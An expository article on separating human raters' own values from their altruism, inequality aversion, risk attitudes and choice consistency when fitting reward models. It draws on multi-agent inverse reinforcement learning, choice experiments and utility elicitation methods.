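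Inequality aversion is harder to transfer than altruism because it depends on where each person's scale starts. Money has a natural zero, but adding a constant to a reward model's scores doesn't change the choices it predicts. With equal weights and ρ = 0, payoffs of 9 and 1 are worse than payoffs of 4 and 4. If the developer adds 10 to every score, the unequal option becomes better, because 19 and 11 are worth about 14.5, while 14 and 14 are worth 14. The unit also matters unless ρ is 0, because doubling one person's scores changes the official's choices just as giving that person a different weight would. Unless something outside the comparisons fixes the zero and the unit, a developer who puts raters' fitted scores into a welfare function has to choose them, and that choice can change which option ranks higher.

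An estimate of α may also apply only to the setting where the researcher measured it. The students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment gave away 23% of their money on average when the price of giving was 1. In two earlier experiments with stricter, "double-blind" anonymity, people gave only 9% and 15%. Raters who believe an employer can see their labels may show more concern for users than they would in private.

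Wording affects people's choices even when everyone's payoffs stay the same. Capraro and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose between an equal division among three participants and an unequal one with a larger total. More people chose the larger total when it was labeled "more generous", and more chose the equal division when it was labeled "more fair". An economist can reduce this effect by using neutral labels, but a developer can't do the same with two answers to a medical question, because the wording is part of what the rater is judging.

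## Observing the same person with different groups

A developer who doesn't know what each answer is worth to Carla can still change who will read it and see how her choices respond. Suppose she compares the same pairs of responses twice, once for beginners and once for experts. The earlier formula for predicting her weights for a new audience can then be turned round:

fitted weights for experts − fitted weights for beginners = βλ(θ_experts − θ_beginners)

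Carla's fitted weights on depth and plain language are (3, 0.75) for experts and (2.25, 1.5) for beginners, a difference of (0.75, −0.75). The experts' own weights are (2, 0.5) and the beginners' are (0.5, 2), a difference of (1.5, −1.5). The first difference is half the second, so βλ must be 0.5. Subtracting half of the beginners' own weights from Carla's fitted weights for beginners leaves (2, 0.5), which is βθ_rater. Dan's fitted weights are (2.25, 1.5) for both audiences, so his βλ is 0.

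With two attributes, the developer has two equations for the single unknown βλ and can use them to check the assumptions. If Carla's weights had changed by (0.75, −0.2), no value of βλ would fit both equations, so at least one assumption would be wrong.

The audiences should want very different things. If their weights differed by only (0.15, −0.15), Carla's would change by (0.075, −0.075), and an error of 0.05 in each component could raise the estimate of βλ from 0.5 to 0.83. With the original audiences, the same error would raise it only to 0.53.

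### Units and beliefs about the audience

The developer now knows βλ but not λ, which is 0.5 if β is 1 and 0.25 if β is 2. Carla's own tradeoff is 4 to 1 in both cases, so a developer who only wants to know her tastes can stop here.

λ is harder to estimate because it compares a point of Carla's welfare with a point of the audience's, which requires a common unit. Suppose the developer learns the audiences' weights from their own comparisons, and both audiences choose with a consistency of 2. Their fitted weights are then (1, 4) and (4, 1), and Carla's change is only 0.25 times the difference between them. Subtracting 0.25 × (4, 1) from (3, 0.75) still gives (2, 0.5), so the estimate of her tastes is unchanged, but the multiplier of 0.25 is half her real λ.

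The choices alone don't determine a unit, but the developer could set one by assuming either that everyone's weights have the same total or that Carla and her readers are equally consistent. Under the second assumption, β cancels and the multiplier is λ itself.

Carla may also care more about some audiences than others. If λ is 0.5 for beginners but 0.2 for experts, her fitted weights for experts are (2.4, 0.6), and the change of (0.15, −0.9) fails the check. The developer can fit a separate λ for each audience, but this uses both equations and leaves none for the check. A third audience would make the check possible again.

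Mistaken beliefs can do more damage, because Carla acts on what she thinks readers want. Suppose she thinks experts don't value plain language and assumes their weights are (2.5, 0). Her fitted weights for experts become (3.25, 0.5), a change of (1, −1) from those for beginners. This passes the check, but the developer, who uses the experts' real weights, estimates βλ as 0.67 and βθ_rater as about (1.92, 0.17). Carla's own tradeoff then appears to be 11.5 to 1 instead of the true 4 to 1. If she instead assumed that everyone shares her tastes, her fitted weights would be (3, 0.75) for both audiences, and she would look as self-interested as Dan.

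People misjudge one another. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared how authors labelled the emotions in their own posts with how other people labelled them. With emotions grouped into broad categories, the median annotator identified 60% of the authors' own labels when annotator and author were demographically similar and 56% when they weren't. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024), raters predicted what other political groups would find offensive. Republicans predicted Democrats' ratings less accurately than Independents did, although Republicans agreed with one another more when predicting for others than when rating for themselves. Agreement among raters about an audience is therefore weak evidence that they understand it. Neither study measured how well raters know which answers readers need.

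The subtraction still works if the developer uses the weights that Carla believes the audience has. The developer could ask her for them or, before she starts, show her what beginners and experts say they want.

### A theorem about agents in groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis, in the paper they presented at the AAMAS 2026 conference on multi-agent systems, study a setting in which nobody has to tell the observer what the audience wants. Their agents play games together, so each agent makes choices of its own and is also part of the audience for the others' choices. For agent i in a group of n, the altruistic reward described earlier is

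R_i = r_i + [λ_i/(n − 1)] × (sum of r_k over the other agents k in the group)

Here r_i is the agent's private reward, which depends only on the current state of the game and the agent's own action. If every agent has λ = −1, the rewards add up to zero and the game is purely competitive. If every agent has λ = n − 1, they all pursue the same total reward and the game is purely cooperative.

The agents know one another's private rewards, and each agent's λ stays the same whoever its partners are. They choose by a forward-looking version of the Bradley–Terry rule, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected long-run value, given how the others behave. When all the agents choose this way, they are in a quantal response equilibrium. In the theory, the observer knows β, which all agents share, and how often each agent takes each action in each state.

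Even if the observer knows everyone's λ, seeing only one group leaves the private rewards ambiguous because the agents plan ahead. For example, a chef who earns a point for delivering soup behaves like one who earns part of the point for picking up the plate, loses that part if she puts the plate back down, and earns the rest on delivery (with a small correction for discounting). *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that, for a single agent, the observer can assign any long-run value to each state and still find a reward function that fits the agent's behavior. A game with 3,420 states therefore has 3,420 numbers that the behavior doesn't determine.

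Observing the agent in a second environment can remove nearly all of this freedom. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that a reward function that explains behaviour in two sufficiently different environments is determined up to a constant. Villin and Dimitrakakis achieve the same effect by changing the agent's partners. If a chef leaves a tomato on the table, one partner may cook it and another may ignore it, so a reward function that explains her behaviour with the first partner may not explain it with the second.

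Their rank condition specifies how different the two groups must be, and it fails if the partners in both groups behave alike. With |S| states, the observer has 2|S| unknown values, one for each state in each group. Each action in each state gives one equation, because the values from both groups must imply the same private reward. The condition holds if these equations have rank 2|S| − 1, so that the only remaining freedom is to add a constant to the reward.

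Some games can never satisfy the condition. Suppose the state includes the weather, which depends only on past weather and not on what the agents do. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a single agent's reward then can't be determined up to a constant, however many environments the agent is observed in. The condition for groups has the same mathematical form, so changing the partners doesn't help either.

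If an agent cares about others, observing only that agent in two suitable groups isn't enough to determine its private reward. Its behaviour also depends on its partners' rewards, which the observer doesn't yet know, so its private reward can still shift by a different amount in each state. Observing every agent in two suitable groups removes this ambiguity. Three groups can be enough for n + 1 agents. For example, three chefs who work in pairs can form three pairs, with each chef in two of them.

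So far the observer has known every λ. The main theorem shows that the same observations are enough when the altruism levels are unknown. If each of n + 1 agents appears in two groups that satisfy the rank condition, the observer can identify every λ exactly and every private reward up to a constant.

### Why a wrong altruism level would show

Suppose the observer overstates an agent's altruism by δ. In each group, the agent then seems to gain an extra δ times its partners' average reward. To keep the predicted behaviour the same, the observer has to cancel this extra amount somewhere else, and there are three places to try:

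- **The agent's long-run values.** The rank condition allows these to change only by a constant, but the partners' average reward varies from state to state.
- **The agent's private reward.** It would have to fall by δ times the partners' average reward. That amount differs between the groups, while the private reward must be the same in both.
- **The partners' private rewards.** The observer could double λ and halve the partners' rewards. But the partners also make choices, and with rewards half as large they would choose less consistently than they actually do.

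Carla's comparisons illustrate the second case. If the developer sets λ to 0.25, with β = 1, the choices Carla made for beginners imply private weights of (2.125, 1), and those she made for experts imply (2.5, 0.625). She has only one set of private weights, so 0.25 must be wrong.

This argument requires the partners' average rewards to differ between the groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis infer this difference from the partners' different behavior. The inference should nearly always hold, but two partners could want different things and still do equally well in every state, which could leave λ ambiguous.

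The third case depends on the agents sharing the same β, which puts their rewards in the same unit. A developer with Carla's labels has no common unit unless Carla and her readers happen to be equally consistent.

### Two methods for limited data

Real datasets capture behaviour only approximately, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that small errors can change the rank. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore use Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior (how plausible each explanation seems before seeing the data) and updates it using the data. For each agent, they estimate one λ and one private reward function across all the groups it appears in. Their methods also estimate β instead of assuming it is known.

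The Direct Reward Posterior tests candidate rewards and altruism levels by computing the equilibrium they would produce and the probability of the observed actions in that equilibrium. This assumes that the agents are in equilibrium. It is slow because each new candidate requires computing a new equilibrium.

The Policy-Oriented Reward Posterior first estimates how each agent behaves in each state, without reference to any reward. It then gives more weight to rewards and altruism levels under which that behaviour would be close to optimal. Villin and Dimitrakakis try two measures of closeness. The imitation gap is how much an agent could gain by switching to its best possible behaviour. The stability gap is how far an agent's behaviour is from what the choice rule predicts, given what its partners do, and is much faster to compute. On their main benchmark, the policy-oriented method with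 the stability gap took 384 seconds on average, compared with 6,200 for the direct method.

### Results in random games

The benchmark consisted of randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four agents took part, so there were four possible groups of three. Every method received 200 recorded games of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or divided equally among the four. For comparison, Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted two existing methods, MAMQL and MAAIRL, to include altruism levels, but didn't extend them to several groups.

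| Method | Error in λ, four groups | Error in λ, one group | Private reward error, four groups | Private reward error, one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 | 0.065 | 0.474 |
| Policy-oriented, imitation gap | 0.392 | 1.431 | 0.338 | 1.003 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.091 | 0.120 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 | – | 1.526 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 | – | 1.555 |

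These are mean squared errors. For λ, random guessing would score 1. If guessing means drawing λ evenly from the permitted range of −5 to 5, the policy-oriented method with the stability gap was typically off by about 0.6 with four groups and 2.4 with one. The paper marks the private reward errors with an extra factor of 1,000, so those columns are useful only for comparing methods.

The direct method did almost as well with one group as with four. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns what behaviour alone can determine, because the method also uses a prior. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior on rewards nearly flat in separate tests, private reward estimates were no better than guessing. The direct method also benefited from the fact that these simulated agents really were in equilibrium.

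It was less reliable in games with four players and 16 states, where it performed worse with more data. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest that larger datasets make the equilibrium harder to fit. The six agents in these games can form 15 groups of four, and using just five of those groups reduced the ambiguity substantially. When the total amount of data is fixed, adding groups leaves fewer recorded games for each one.

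Both methods also worked less well when the agents behaved almost randomly or almost without error. Estimates of λ were more sensitive to the researchers' settings than estimates of private rewards were.

### Results in the kitchen

The researchers used the three-chef cooking game described earlier to test whether better estimates lead to better help. Each method received 1,000 recorded games, either all from one pair of chefs or divided among the three pairs. The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI partner and varied its altruism from −8 to 8. They compared how well the remaining chef did with this partner and with one that knew everyone's true rewards.

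| Source of the partner's behaviour | Error in λ | Private reward error | Error in the chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Policy-oriented, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the replaced chef | – | – | 0.548 |

With MAMQL, the existing method mentioned earlier, the partner didn't help the other chef more as its intended altruism rose. MAMQL had data from only one pair, so this failure could be due to either the algorithm or the data. The policy-oriented method provides a fairer test because it used the same algorithm and the same amount of data with one pair and with three. Its error in the chef's results was 13 times as large with one pair, which is good evidence that observing different groups matters.

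The method's success depended more on learning the chefs' private rewards than on learning their altruism. The error in λ was 0.008 relative to guessing, so if guessing again means a draw from −5 to 5, the typical miss is about 0.26. The chefs' real altruism levels all lay between −0.25 and 0, so the estimates may not have shown which chef was more hostile. This doesn't matter for the AI partner, because the researchers set its altruism and it needs only the chefs' private rewards.

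### From simulated agents to human raters

All of this evidence comes from simulated agents that follow the assumed choice rule. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that their measures of near-optimal behaviour may not capture human irrationality. The games are also small. The kitchen was the largest that fitted in the computer's memory, and the researchers left methods for larger environments to future work.

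Villin and Dimitrakakis think it reasonable to assume that agents who are familiar with each other know one another's rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* objects that people can't see how rewarding an experience is for someone else, and that success in simulations that reveal this information doesn't show what would happen without it. The assumption is especially doubtful for raters, because they usually don't know the chatbot users who will read the answers. *Inferring Hidden Motives* suggests that people give more help to those who are worse off, and if so, a constant λ is doubtful too.

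The theorem also applies to agents whose actions change what happens next, whereas a rater only compares two finished answers. Readers don't respond to Carla's choice with moves of their own, so the developer doesn't need the rank condition, and the audiences only have to want different things. But Carla's labels don't include any choices by the readers, so the developer has to measure the readers' weights separately. Raters who labelled answers for themselves and for one another would provide both kinds of data, though no published experiment appears to have tried this.

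*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to real behaviour, using recordings of animals foraging together, and finds different rewards for leaders and followers. The method separates what an animal wants from what it expects the others to do by assuming that its expectations match how the others actually behave. The paper makes a weaker claim about what it recovers, because it looks for rewards that are compatible with the behaviour without claiming that they are the only possible ones. It also doesn't divide an animal's reward into a private part and concern for others.

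The closest experiments with people use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Washington University in St. Louis reports that people who were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than a control group, even when this brought them no benefit then or later. In the follow-up study, *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals or to other people's. They rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have increased their current and future earnings.

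Neither study estimates λ, and a positive λ can't explain a rejection within a single round, since the rejection leaves both players worse off. The participants may have been teaching the AI a standard of fairness. If Carla applies a different standard to answers for beginners than to answers for experts, her fitted weights will also change for that reason, and the developer may mistake the change for concern about what each audience wants.

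## Separating values from attitudes to risk

Even when a rater judges only for herself, her choices depend on her attitude to risk as well as her values. Suppose two raters, Eva and Finn, compare two plans for reorganising their office records. The first would certainly save 40 hours of work. The second has an even chance of saving 100 hours or none, an average of 50. Both raters choose the first plan, but for different reasons.

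Eva values each extra hour less than the one before. If x hours are worth √x to her, the sure plan is worth 6.3 and the risky plan is worth either 10 or 0, which averages 5. Finn values every hour equally but dislikes risk as such. He treats an even chance of success as if it were 35%, so the risky plan is worth only 35 hours to him.

Expected utility, the standard economic theory of risky choice, assumes that people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. It therefore attributes all caution to the curve of the utility function, which is correct for Eva but not for Finn. Going from 40 hours to 100 is worth about 0.6 times as much to Eva as going from 0 to 40, but 1.5 times as much to Finn. An assistant that could save either one person's first 40 hours or another person's next 60 would need this ratio to choose between them, even though neither option involves risk.

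### Advice whose results nobody has seen

Raters often judge advice before anyone knows how it will turn out. If a user asks which plan to adopt, the rater reads two recommendations and has to imagine how many hours each would save. A third rater, Gita, values every hour equally and doesn't mind risk, but she believes the risky plan has a 35% chance of working. Like Finn, she values the plan at 35 hours, so with the same β she chooses it equally often.

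A system that has the correct probability, 50%, should recommend the risky plan to Gita, who would want it if she knew the odds, and the sure plan to Eva. For Finn, the developer has to decide whether his dislike of risk is part of what he wants or a distortion of it. But a reward model trained on the three raters' labels just learns to favour the recommendation that sounds safe.

That lesson may not transfer to other stakes. Suppose the choice is between 99 hours for certain and an even chance of 95 or 105. Eva's curve is almost straight over this short range, so she values the gamble at about 99.9 certain hours and prefers it. Finn still gives the better outcome a weight of 35%, so he values the gamble at 98.5 hours and prefers the certain 99. A developer who had seen only their first choice would have no reason to expect this disagreement.

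### Choosing a society without knowing one's place in it

Attitudes to risk can also look like concern for equality when people choose between societies behind a veil of ignorance, a thought experiment that Rawls made famous. People can't favour themselves because they don't know which position they will occupy. But a purely selfish person can still treat the choice as a lottery over her own future, and may choose a more equal society only because she dislikes risk.

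Suppose half the people in one society have 9 units of income and half have 1, while everyone in another society has 4. Economists often describe attitudes to risk with the utility function

u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r)

Here r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and u(x) is log x when r = 1. At r = 0, u is a straight line, and it curves more as r increases. A selfish person with r = 1 values the unequal society as much as a sure income of 3 and the equal society at 4, so she chooses the equal one. The inequality-averse official described earlier, with equal weights and ρ = 0, assigned them the same values. In general, a selfish person who thinks she is equally likely to occupy any position makes the same choices as an impartial official with ρ = 1 − r.

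Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2025), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, study a common measure of social welfare that applies the same function to each person's income and adds up the results, with a coefficient of inequality aversion in place of r. At a coefficient of 3, giving one person an extra dollar justifies taking up to $8 (2³) from somebody with double the income. They cite surveys in which people chose between income distributions, where the average coefficient was 2.9 among students and 3.27 in Ontario. If respondents imagined not knowing which place in the distribution would be theirs, a selfish person with r = 3 would have given the same answers.

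The same coefficient can seem reasonable or extreme depending on how a researcher presents it. Fleurbaey and Zambrano show that, starting from equal incomes, someone with a coefficient of 3 would never push one person below about 70% of the starting level, however much another person gained. This may seem a modest protection. As an attitude to personal risk, the same coefficient means turning down a bet with an even chance of losing 30% of one's income, however large the prize for winning. A person could easily accept the first and reject the second, and her concern for equality would then be more than self-interested caution.

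### Measuring the two attitudes separately

A researcher can test whether inequality aversion is more than risk aversion by asking the same people to choose between lotteries that affect only themselves and between societies. Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson‐Stenman (2005) did this with imagined lotteries and societies in *Are People Inequality‐Averse, or Just Risk‐Averse?*. The median coefficient of relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3. Most people were also inequality-averse beyond what their risk aversion explained, meaning that they would pay something to live in a more equal society.

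Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, measured both attitudes in terms of life satisfaction. They recruited 300 people online in April 2025, using quotas to match the UK population on age, sex and party, and analysed 297 responses. Participants read about five imaginary lives, from someone with a job they loved and a close family to someone too ill to work or visit friends. The median ratings of these lives ran from 10 down to 2 on a 0-to-10 scale.

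In the personal questions, participants imagined a medical decision between a certain life and a gamble on a better or worse one. The first gamble had a 1 in 2 chance of the worse life. If a participant refused it, the researchers lowered the chance to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, and eventually to 1 in a million. In the societal questions, participants acted as a policymaker choosing between the same life for everyone and a policy that made some people better off and others worse off. The researchers reminded them that the policy would affect them too, in a way they couldn't know in advance.

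In a single personal gamble, the median participant refused a 1 in 2 chance of the worse life but accepted a 1 in 5 chance. The researchers placed the point of indifference between these odds, at about 32%, which implies that the possible loss mattered 2.2 times as much as the possible gain. In societal gambles between living states, the median participant refused a 1 in 5 chance but accepted 1 in 10, which implies that the loss mattered 6.1 times as much as the gain.

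Excluding gambles that could end in death, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% were averse to societal inequality. Cooper and colleagues report that 73% were more averse to inequality than to personal risk, but the column heading in their results table is "at least as averse", so the figure may include ties. A purely selfish person behind the veil would be equally averse to both. The two attitudes were still correlated (0.62), so people who took more risks for themselves also tended to accept more inequality.

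The gap is good evidence that people don't treat a society as merely a lottery for themselves, but it doesn't show that they dislike inequality itself. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may be more cautious when their decision affects others. The personal questions also always came first and always had a medical setting. The size of the gap is uncertain too, because the odds moved in large steps. On a single gamble, two people with true ratios of 3.9 and 4.1 would score 2.2 and 6.1.

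Changing the audience is a less reliable method if raters are more cautious for other people than for themselves. Suppose Carla judges financial advice first for herself and then for beginners. Her labels may shift towards safe investments because she is more careful with other people's money. A developer could wrongly attribute this shift to her knowledge of what beginners want, and would then misestimate her altruism level.

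Carlsson and colleagues found that left-wing voters were more averse to both risk and inequality, whereas Cooper and colleagues found no relationship between either attitude and political alignment. The studies used different samples and different goods, so attitudes to unequal incomes may vary with political alignment even if attitudes to unequal life satisfaction don't.

### How much of the caution is about value

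Cooper and colleagues also tested what would happen if some participants were like Finn. In prospect theory, a theory from psychology, people can give probabilities more or less weight than they deserve, and many people overweight small ones. The researchers extended a weighting function from earlier work to the tiny chances in their survey. Under this function, people treat a 1 in a million chance as if it were about 1 in 500.

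They then asked what single level of life satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the UK's actual distribution, which averages 7.45. The answer was 0.46 to 1.76 points below the average without the correction and 0.30 to 0.74 points below with it, depending on which gambles they used and how they combined participants. The same choices therefore imply very different values for low and high life satisfaction, depending on how people process probabilities. The correction is a guess, because nobody has measured these weights for chances below 1 in 100, according to Cooper and colleagues.

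Even a developer who knew the weights would have to decide whether to apply the correction. The correction makes sense if Finn has misunderstood what an even chance means. But Cooper and colleagues point out that correcting people's stated preferences this way conflicts with the principles of direct democracy, since it is a bold claim that a statistical model's estimate of what voters want is more accurate than what they say they want. A developer who overrides a rater's caution makes the same claim about the rater.

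### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

A developer might try to handle risk by including r in the reward model and estimating it from choices. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that the usual way of doing this, with a random utility model, can fail badly. Random utility models add random error to the utility of each option. The best-known example is the Bradley–Terry rule, which economists call a logit.

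Suppose a rater chooses between $10 for certain and an even chance of $5 or $20. With β = 1 and the utility function above, the probability that she takes the gamble is σ(gamble's average utility − utility of $10):

| Risk aversion r | Gamble's advantage in utility | Probability of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | −0.038 | 0.490 |
| 3 | −0.006 | 0.499 |

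The first three rows make sense, because a more risk-averse person should gamble less. But between r = 1.5 and r = 3 the predicted probability of gambling rises. As r increases, the utilities of all these amounts shrink towards zero, and so do the differences between them. The random error stays the same size, so it eventually outweighs the rater's preference for the safe option. At very high r, the model predicts that she chooses almost at random.

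This makes r hard to estimate. Values of 1.15 and 2 both predict that the rater gambles 49.4% of the time, so the developer couldn't tell them apart even with unlimited choices between these two options. The lowest probability of gambling the model allows is about 49.0%, at r = 1.44. If a rater gambles only 10% of the time and the developer keeps β = 1, the best-fitting r is still 1.44, however cautious she really is. The developer can match the 10% by raising β, but r = 1.44 with β = 57 and r = 3 with β = 390 fit these choices equally well.

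Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this reversal occurs for every pair of gambles in which less risk-averse people prefer one and more risk-averse people prefer the other. It occurs with this utility function, with the other one that economists commonly use, and with any independent random error of the usual kind. Larger payoffs make the reversal worse. If all the amounts in the example were 100 times as large, the rater would still be indifferent at r = 1, but the reversal would begin at about r = 1.15.

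To see whether this matters in practice, they re-estimated risk aversion for 253 people from an earlier experiment. The average r was 0.66 under the standard model and 0.75 under a model without the reversal. For the most risk-averse participants, the standard model gave 1.46 and the other model gave 1.87. The true values are unknown, but the theory predicts that the standard model will give lower estimates, especially for more risk-averse people, as it did here.

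### Putting the error somewhere else

Apesteguia and Ballester instead recommend a random-parameter model, in which the error affects r itself. The rater's caution varies a little between occasions, and she gambles whenever her r at that moment is below 1, the level at which she is indifferent. If the error has a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, the probability that she gambles is σ(1 − r), which always falls as risk aversion rises. It is 73% at r = 0, 38% at r = 1.5 and 12% at r = 3.

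A drawback of this solution is that it rules out mistakes when one option is better at every level of r. It predicts that a rater would never pick $9 over $10, for instance, so a single slip would contradict the model. Raters do slip, so the developer has to add a second kind of error and estimate its size too. The developer also needs to know the payoffs and their probabilities, which a pair of written answers rarely includes. Finally, the model doesn't distinguish Eva from Finn, because it still explains all caution by the curve of the utility function.

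Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, keep the error on utility and avoid the reversal by changing the utility function:

utility = average return − a × average squared return

The coefficient a measures risk aversion. It multiplies a fixed quantity, so the difference between two options changes linearly with a. In the example above, the gamble's advantage is 2.5 − 112.5a. With β = 1, the rater gambles 92% of the time at a = 0, 50% at a = 0.022 and 4% at a = 0.05. But at a = 0.05 the function peaks at $10, and $20 is worth less than $5, so the formula is reasonable only over a limited range of payoffs.

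If the options vary enough, a researcher can use this function to estimate risk aversion and choice consistency together. The effect of average return on the log odds is β, and the effect of squared return divided by β is −a. This works because the formula sets the value of one unit of average return to 1, which is a choice of units like those discussed at the start.

The subjects in this study were twelve language models. Each chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, and answered with a single letter. All twelve were risk-averse, with values of a from about 0.003 to 0.011. The scale parameter, which corresponds to β, varied much more, from 0.04 to 1.48.

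For seven of the models, Buchanan and Foster could read the internal scores behind each choice, which nobody can do with a human rater. Even so, the models' choices depended partly on the order of the options, and adding a clearly inferior third portfolio changed the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. The study demonstrates the statistical method but provides no evidence about how well it would work on human labels.

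### Asking questions in which risk cancels out

A simpler approach is to remove risk from the comparisons by giving each plan a fee and a guaranteed number of hours saved. If Eva will pay more for her first 40 hours than for the next 60, and Finn will pay 1.5 times as much for the next 60 as for the first 40, the developer has measured the curves of their values without any gambles. This assumes that a dollar matters equally however many hours a plan saves, and that each extra dollar doesn't matter more as the fee grows. The comparisons also don't show how raters want a system to handle risk, and most advice involves some.

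Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, found a way to use gambles so that the probabilities cancel. In their "tradeoff method", the person compares two gambles on the same event, such as a coin landing heads:

- x₁ hours saved on heads and 10 on tails
- 30 hours saved on heads and 20 on tails

The researcher adjusts x₁ until the person finds the gambles equally good. In the next question, x₁ takes the place of 30, and the researcher looks for the x₂ that makes x₂ on heads and 10 on tails as good as x₁ on heads and 20 on tails. Let w be the weight the person gives to heads and v the weight she gives to tails. The two answers imply

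w[u(x₁) − u(30)] = v[u(20) − u(10)]

w[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = v[u(20) − u(10)]

The right-hand sides are the same, so u(x₁) − u(30) = u(x₂) − u(x₁). Going from 30 hours to x₁ is worth exactly as much as going from x₁ to x₂, whatever w and v are, provided w isn't zero and both weights stay the same in every question. A third question gives another step of equal value. Eva and Finn would answer as follows:

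| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva (values √x, takes the odds at face value) | 46.1 | 65.6 | 88.5 |
| Finn (values every hour equally, gives heads a weight of 35%) | 48.6 | 67.1 | 85.7 |

Eva's steps grow from 16 hours to 19 and then 23, because she needs more and more hours to gain the same value. Finn's steps are all just under 19 hours, so the value he places on hours rises in a straight line. The developer can now conclude that Finn's choice of the sure 40 hours came from his attitude to risk.

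The method works even if the person has no idea how likely the event is. Wakker and Deneffe suggest using events such as the success of an operation, or telling people that an outcome will "probably" happen. They tested the method on imagined amounts of money and years of life. People were more risk-averse about years of life than about money, but their utility curves for the two were similar. The extra caution apparently came from how people dealt with risk, whereas an analyst who assumed expected utility would have attributed it to a faster decline in the value of additional years.

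Wakker and Deneffe acknowledge that the method usually needs a few more questions than competing methods and that its gambles are more complicated. Each answer also becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake affects everything after it. For reward learning, the main difficulty is that the researcher must adjust one outcome until the rater is indifferent. This is easy with hours or dollars, but a developer can't make a paragraph of medical advice exactly 3% more useful.

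### Judging advice after seeing how it turned out

Developers can also collect judgments after the risk has resolved. *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome of an AI system's advice before they judge it. The researchers tested this on three tasks in which the system acted as a consultant, and in experiments with people. Compared with standard training on immediate feedback, the method significantly improved how well users did while keeping their satisfaction high.

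Hindsight helps most with raters like Gita, whose beliefs about the odds no longer matter once she sees the result. But the developer now depends on the simulator for accurate odds. The paper notes that a simple simulation may not capture many-stage processes whose causes and effects unfold over a long time.

Hindsight can also mix luck into the labels. If Eva, Finn and Gita rarely make mistakes and each sees one simulated outcome for each plan, all three will prefer the risky plan when it happens to save 100 hours and the sure plan when it doesn't, so each plan wins half the time. If the risky plan instead had a 60% chance of saving 41 hours and otherwise saved none, it would win 60% of the comparisons against a sure 40 hours, although it saves only 24.6 hours on average. If the developer records only the winner and fits the reward model to the advice, the system will learn to recommend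 the worse plan.

The developer can avoid this by fitting the reward model to the outcomes instead of the advice, and averaging the scores using the right probabilities. For Eva, this would correctly favour the sure 40 hours if the scores captured how much less she values the later hours. For Finn, it would favour the gamble, because his dislike of risk affects only choices he makes before he knows the result.

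## Separating values from noise and scale

A fitted weight is the product βθ, where β is how consistently a rater chooses and θ is how much she cares about an attribute, so a large weight can mean either is high. The ratios between her weights still show her tradeoffs, because β cancels out. But comparing weights across raters, tasks or languages can mislead, because β may differ between them.

Suppose a bilingual rater's private weights on technical depth and plain language are (2, 1) in both languages. She reads the first language easily (β = 1) and the second with effort (β = 0.5), so her fitted weights are (2, 1) in the first and (1, 0.5) in the second. A developer could wrongly report that she cares half as much about both attributes in her second language.

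### Why the steadier rater counts more

The same problem distorts totals across raters. Suppose Hugo and Iris judge responses only for themselves:

| | Private weights | β | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | (2, 1) | 1 | (2, 1) |
| Iris | (1, 2) | 0.25 | (0.25, 0.5) |
| Total | (3, 3) | | (2.25, 1.5) |

Taken together, Hugo and Iris care equally about depth and plain language, but in the total of their fitted weights, a point of depth is worth 1.5 points of plain language. Hugo's fitted weights make up 80% of that total because he chooses four times as consistently as Iris. A response that is 4 points deeper than another but 5 points less plain scores 1.5 points higher under the fitted total and 3 points lower under the private weights.

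The total also equals Carla's fitted weights when she chose for beginners. A developer who sees only (2.25, 1.5) can't tell whether it comes from one altruistic rater or from two self-interested raters who disagree. The individual labels would help, because Hugo and Iris together pick response A over response B 41% of the time, compared with 32% for Carla.

A low β can reflect attributes missing from the model as well as a rater's carelessness. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* explains that the error term in a choice model covers everything the researcher left out, including a person's taste for unlisted attributes. If Iris cares mostly about tone and the model omits it, her choices will look noisy even if she never changes her mind.

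### A test for equal weights under different scale

Researchers in discrete choice, the branch of statistics that studies choices from surveys and markets, call this multiplier "scale". Most of their models set it to 1. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes a debate in which some researchers argue that much of the variation in consumers' weights is a pure scale effect, with all of a person's weights scaled up or down by the same factor.

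Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published the standard test in 1993. The researcher fits three models to the choices of two groups:

1. Each group has its own weights.
2. The groups share the same weights, except that one group's are all multiplied by a constant.
3. The groups share exactly the same weights.

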